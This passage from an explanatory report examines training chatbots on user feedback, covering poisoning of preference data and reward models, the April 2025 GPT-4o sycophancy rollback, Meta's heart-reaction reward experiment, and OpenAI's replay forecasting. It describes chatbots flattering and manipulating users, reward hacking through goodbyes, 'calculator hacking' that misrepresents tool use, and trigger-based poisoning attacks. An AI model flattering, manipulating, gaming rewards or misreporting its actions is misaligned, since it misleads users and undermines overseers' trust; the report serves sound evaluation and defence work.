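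The method was tested with 30% of 160,000 comparisons reversed, a deliberately severe attack. When the attacker had reversed the comparisons with the largest effect, the method brought the resulting model closer to one trained on clean data, reducing the distance between them from 0.155 to 0.018, where 0 means identical. This was close to a best case, because the method removed the same comparisons that the attacker had reversed. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, combining the method with a penalty on large changes was only 9.3% better than using the penalty alone. The method also throws away honest comparisons, and in smaller attacks that loss could outweigh the benefit.

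None of these limits would have helped against the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, because each susceptible user gave an ordinary number of ratings and no account showed suspicious activity.

### Rerunning reports and comparing models

Rerunning a reported prompt can expose a user who invented a failure. It is less useful against false votes, because the model did write the answers. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* drew the false claim from the two small models in 47% and 68% of tries, and from GPT-5 in 43%, so a developer who reran them would have confirmed that the model produces it. Asking the same question without the user's framing would also help. If the model then answers correctly, the bad answer depended on the framing, and a vote for it deserves little weight. For honest users, the developer could rerun the conversation with the tool's error visible and see that the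 chatbot had lied. These are proposals, and none of the studies here measured them as defences.

Several of the studies compared the trained model with an untouched one, and the damage mostly did not show up on general tests. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 10% of their reward model's training data, it scored 74.1% on prompts without the trigger, compared with 73.1% when none of the data was poisoned. In the upper-bound test of *LLM Hypnosis*, the model scored 62.9% on general knowledge, compared with 63.2% before training. When 2% of Williams and colleagues' users were susceptible, the manipulative chatbot did no worse than the original on tests of flattery and toxic language.

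The comparison should work better on the prompts that users rated, because those would include an attacker's trigger and the background that marks a user as susceptible. The developer could run both models on these prompts and have people read the answers that changed most. Williams and colleagues tested part of this idea by having a language model judge answers from the training conversations. The model detected open encouragement of harmful urges but often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking conversations. Outside researchers can't easily do this check because they don't have the conversations.

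## What has been observed in deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have user conversations that outside researchers lack. OpenAI and Meta have described what happened when they rewarded a deployed model for pleasing its users. OpenAI has also tested whether replaying old conversations can predict how a new model will behave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began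 restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains these updates with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and following the Model Spec, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and added fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together had weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

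Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As a made-up example, suppose the bank's chatbot reviews a customer's savings plan, and the combined rewards put an honest review 1 point ahead of a flattering one. Three changes each shift the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest review still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. After all three, the flattering review leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

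OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward flattery. This doesn't establish that thumbs-ups caused it, because OpenAI didn't publish the weight of the new reward or results for a version of the update without it. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI's two accounts don't quite match. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. In the second, it called the ratings an additional reward introduced in the GPT‑4o update. Both could be true if the ratings had previously entered training in another way, but OpenAI doesn't explain. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

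OpenAI's test results before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, a live trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also used as a reward in training, so we would expect a model that had learned to please raters to pass.

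The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its metrics were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an early trial phase for volunteers and to announce even subtle updates. It said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

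### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has run a live test that isolates the effect of a user reward much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the reward on the heart, or "Love reaction", that people can leave on Meta AI chatbot answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets one. They chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying. The link may not be causal, since people who enjoy the chatbot may both leave more hearts and keep using it.

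They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart, oversampling answers with hearts to make up 10% of the data. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the reader had liked it. In a side experiment on public data, a reward model trained on single labelled answers was only 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs. This is encouraging for developers who have collected many thumbs-downs, but the single labels came from splitting up annotators' comparisons, so they were probably cleaner than users' reactions.

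Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at r = 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to correct those scores.

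They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The last two columns come from offline tests.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
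| 0.1 (moderate) | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 (aggressive) | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to about 1,100 and 1,280. The smaller gain is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user kept typing gibberish, and the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

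Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and classed it as free of visible reward hacking. But its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled, from 7 to 20 in 1,000. Somebody reading a few hundred answers could easily miss that increase unless they knew which word to count.

Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on predicted hearts rose. Han and colleagues put the loss at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Their introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which overstates the helpfulness result. The extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone matters most. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they left this for future work.

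### Ratings as a ranking score

Another Meta team, which builds the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against rewarding its models directly for predicted reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. The team found several reasons why a chatbot could exploit these predictions.

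One problem is that a user's rating can come several turns after the chatbot's useful response. A customer might ask her bank's chatbot to move some money, answer when it asks which account she means, and press thumbs-up only when it confirms the transfer. A model trained on her ratings learns to associate approval with long final answers rather than clarifying questions. A chatbot rewarded by that model will tend to guess the account instead of asking.

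Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots thank each other and say good night. The researchers link this bias to the flattery in GPT-4o. The same pattern produced the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' test.

The share of positive ratings also differs greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings were positive for one task and 60% for another, a model could predict ratings fairly well just by recognising the task, without learning which of two answers to the same request is better. The researchers saw a related problem when their models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

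On users' conversations, a reward model scored version 12 of the chatbot higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations with internal testers, this win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, the share of days on which people used the chatbot barely changed, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. Because of this failed release, the team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot has learned to produce responses that score well with the reward model instead of responses that people like.

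The team still uses two of the predictions, those for thumbs-ups and continued conversations. It takes prompts from recent traffic, samples several answers to each, and ranks them mainly with a model trained on paid annotators' preferences, using the two predictions as additional scores. If the top answer scores high enough, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate. User reactions therefore only help choose among answers that existing models write.

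That limits exploitation but doesn't rule it out. Han and colleagues' training also picked the best of four answers, but over roughly 10,000 steps as the chatbot changed, so a slight preference for goodbyes could build up. *CharacterFlywheel* rebuilds its set of examples once for each version, and people compare the results before the next round.

The same team also trained on failures from live traffic, which is closer to what the bank's developer wants to do. Some users who wrote in Hindi got answers in English. The team built training examples from these cases and collected extra preference pairs, because the reward model was biased towards English answers. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. This is a large improvement, but the fault is easy to recognise and nobody was trying to cause it.

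In one of the team's smaller experiments, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic increased use among active users by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier versions, so reports may lose some of their value as they age. In another, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the chatbot's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the training prompts. A reported conversation could pass on its faults in the same way, so the developer may need to clean up the chatbot's earlier replies before training on it.

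### Replaying real conversations before release

Before releasing a fix, the bank's developer wants to know how often the new model will fail and whether the fix has caused other faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI now uses for this. It takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations and deletes everything after each sampled message. The new model writes the next answer, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same grading model is used to measure the actual rate.

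The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, partly for replay and partly to check the forecasts. It excluded business accounts, so it would not have included the bank's customers. It also excluded conversations with attached files, so it could not have detected a chatbot following a hidden instruction in an uploaded brochure.

Williams and colleagues compared their replay forecasts with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of prompts from real traffic on which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison shows how well a collection of such failure prompts predicts how models behave in ordinary use. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the failure prompts in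 7 (54%). Three of the failure prompts' six misses were ties, because none of the models failed on any of the prompts about extremism. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the failure prompts in 16.

Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. But rates often change little between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall, and the replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 faults. It did better on the 11 faults whose rates changed most, where it was closer for eight.

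The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculating in the browser while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

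In the first row, the replay predicted that the rate of a common fault would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. In the last two rows, it predicted a fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

The last fault, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, is the only new kind of misbehaviour that the method found. GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had looked something up. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI traced the fault to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through the replayed answers would have revealed the fault before GPT-5.1's release. However, they ran that search afterwards, and a single fairly common fault is limited evidence that the method would find others.

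The later forecast for the same fault was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, such as how tools behaved. The researchers could tell because replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 also gave the wrong rates. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI pre-registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the real rates, but the forecasts used in the main analysis date from after the model's release. The team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the replay system and registered new ones on 20 April. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The advantage over the failure prompts has a p-value of 0.047 in the final analysis, compared with 0.13 using the original forecasts.

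Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the study's conventional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. A detector asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time; guessing would give 50%. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which produced about half as many high-severity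 warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is unclear whether this method would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. The 20 faults include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not flattery in general. The method also regenerates only one answer, and the harm from flattery may build up over many answers.

### A version with public data

Outside researchers can try to forecast misaligned behavior using public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. For recent models, the forecasts were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates, although the conversations were two to three years old. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the replayed conversations, at a rate similar to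 that in real traffic.

In the main study, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The errors were much larger for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use it to look for common faults in ordinary chat, but not to certify that one model is slightly safer than another.

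Its own customers' past conversations would be a better source for the bank than either. Even a small bank could replay a few thousand of them, with permission, although it would learn little about rare failures.

### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose the developer replays n conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

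(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a popular product, because a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate.

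The calculation holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300,000 clean results rule out only rates above 2 in 100,000. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would raise about 300 alarms in the same sample, and people would have to read them all to establish that none was real.

Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example, because a single odd answer is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times. They had about 700,000 conversations and allowed for up to ten new faults, so they could rule out only faults more common than about 1 in 35,000. By the simple rule, the same sample would rule out a known fault more common than about 1 in 230,000. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

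Showing that a fix has made a rare failure rarer takes still more data. If the old model fails twice in 100,000 conversations and the new one once, the developer needs roughly 2.4 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In that many conversations, the old model would be expected to fail about 47 times and the new one about 24, and chance alone typically shifts the difference between them by about 8.

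Independence is a strong assumption too, because near-copies of a popular prompt weaken it. Old conversations also can't include attacks people invent after the fix. A replay with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate only for traffic like the sample.

### Why a prompt used in training is no longer a fair test

Once a model has trained on the reported prompts, they are no longer a fair test of the fix, because the model can pass just by having memorised them. The developer might still prefer to test on them, since they contain far more failures than ordinary traffic. But the rule of 3/n doesn't apply to them, because they are not a random sample of the prompts the model will receive later.

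Reported prompts can exaggerate a new model's improvement even if the developer never trains on them. Each prompt was reported because the old model failed on it at least once. Suppose the old model fails on each of 1,000 reported prompts 10% of the time. Rerunning it on them would produce about 100 failures, which looks like a 90% improvement over the original 1,000 although the model hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to run both the old and new models on the same prompts, held out of training.

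A good result on difficult prompts may not carry over to ordinary use. On OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, unsafe answers about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, but in real traffic they fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 answers. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers in traffic. The replay was also wrong about the direction of this change. OpenAI still tests new models on difficult requests from production. These tests are good evidence about known kinds of hard cases, but weaker evidence about how often users will see a failure.

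Held-out prompts also become less reliable as a test when developers use them repeatedly to choose between fixes. If a developer tries 20 fixes and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will be partly luck. *CharacterFlywheel* describes keeping test conversations completely separate from training conversations and replacing the prompts for some tests from time to time. OpenAI now also gives some information about this separation. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it added details of which alignment tests it had built after training, and warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

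Some evidence suggests that tests made from real failures can guide useful fixes. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, then turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It found that improving the model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. OpenAI also rebuilt other safeguards at the same time, including its monitoring, so the tests may explain only part of the improvement.

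### What company records leave out

Experiments on small models can't match the scale of records from deployed chatbots, or reproduce the reactions of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. A laboratory study probably wouldn't have predicted that rewarding a chatbot for heart reactions from users would teach it to say goodbye. But it is hard to work out from these records what caused a change in a chatbot's behavior.

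Comparing failure rates before and after an update is particularly unreliable. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that the rate of a typical fault varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Part of the variation came from changes to the model's instructions and other adjustments, and part may have come from changes in users' habits. If reports about fund recommendations halve after the bank's fix, the developer can't tell whether the fix worked or customers lost interest in the trick.

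A/B tests avoid this by running the versions at the same time, but they measure the combined effect of every difference between the versions. Han and colleagues varied one weight, so they could attribute the goodbyes to the reward for hearts. OpenAI's April update combined several changes, so its A/B test could not separate their effects. *CharacterFlywheel* likewise acknowledges that the growth in use over the eight versions after the public launch was not entirely due to the new models.

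Companies also choose what to measure and publish. Meta's two teams judged success mainly by hearts and by how much people used the product, neither of which shows whether the answers were true. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from a chart of live results, and *CharacterFlywheel* gives percentage gains in use without the underlying levels. OpenAI published the forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21 as well as its successes, but outsiders can't know which failed experiments went unpublished.

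None of these records includes a comparison between two models that differ only in whether they were trained on users' failure prompts. That comparison would matter most to the bank's developer, and Meta's test with hearts shows that a company can run one like it on live traffic.
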